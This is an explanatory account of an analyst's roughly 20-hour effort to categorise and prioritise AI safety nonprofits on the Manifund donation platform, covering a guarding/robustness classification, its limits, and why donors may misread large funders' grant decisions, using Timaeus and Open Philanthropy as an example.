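An analyst spent about 20 hours trying to prioritise AI safety organisations by theory of change on Manifund, an online platform where donors fund charitable projects. The analyst found the usual division between technical and policy work unhelpful and drew a different one. "Guarding" organisations develop checks to ensure that companies build and release AI models only when it is safe. "Robustness" organisations develop techniques that help models pass such checks, or operate safely without them. The analyst also separated work aimed at superintelligence from work on nearer-term systems, and put organisations that support the others in a "facilitating" group.

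This division puts a laboratory that tests models in the same group as campaigners for stricter rules, because both want to stop unsafe releases. But it leaves out how each expects to stop them. The laboratory may expect developers to act on evidence, while the campaigners expect them to act only when the law requires it. Some organisations also do too many kinds of work to fit in one group.

The analyst listed 13 nonprofits doing robustness work relevant to superintelligence and found that six were publicly seeking donations. The analyst could not rank those six with any confidence. The list depended on what was easy to find online. Redwood Research mostly works on nearer-term systems, but the analyst included it because it had published several accounts of how its work might help with superintelligence. The analyst could have left out an organisation with an equally good but unpublished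 theory.

Donors to small projects also worry that if large funders have passed over a project, they may know something bad about it. The analyst couldn't tell from public information why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus but not others on the list, some of which might never have applied. Timaeus had received start-up money through Manifund several months before Open Philanthropy supported it. A donor who checked Open Philanthropy's grants in the meantime would not have found Timaeus, and could easily have assumed it had been rejected.
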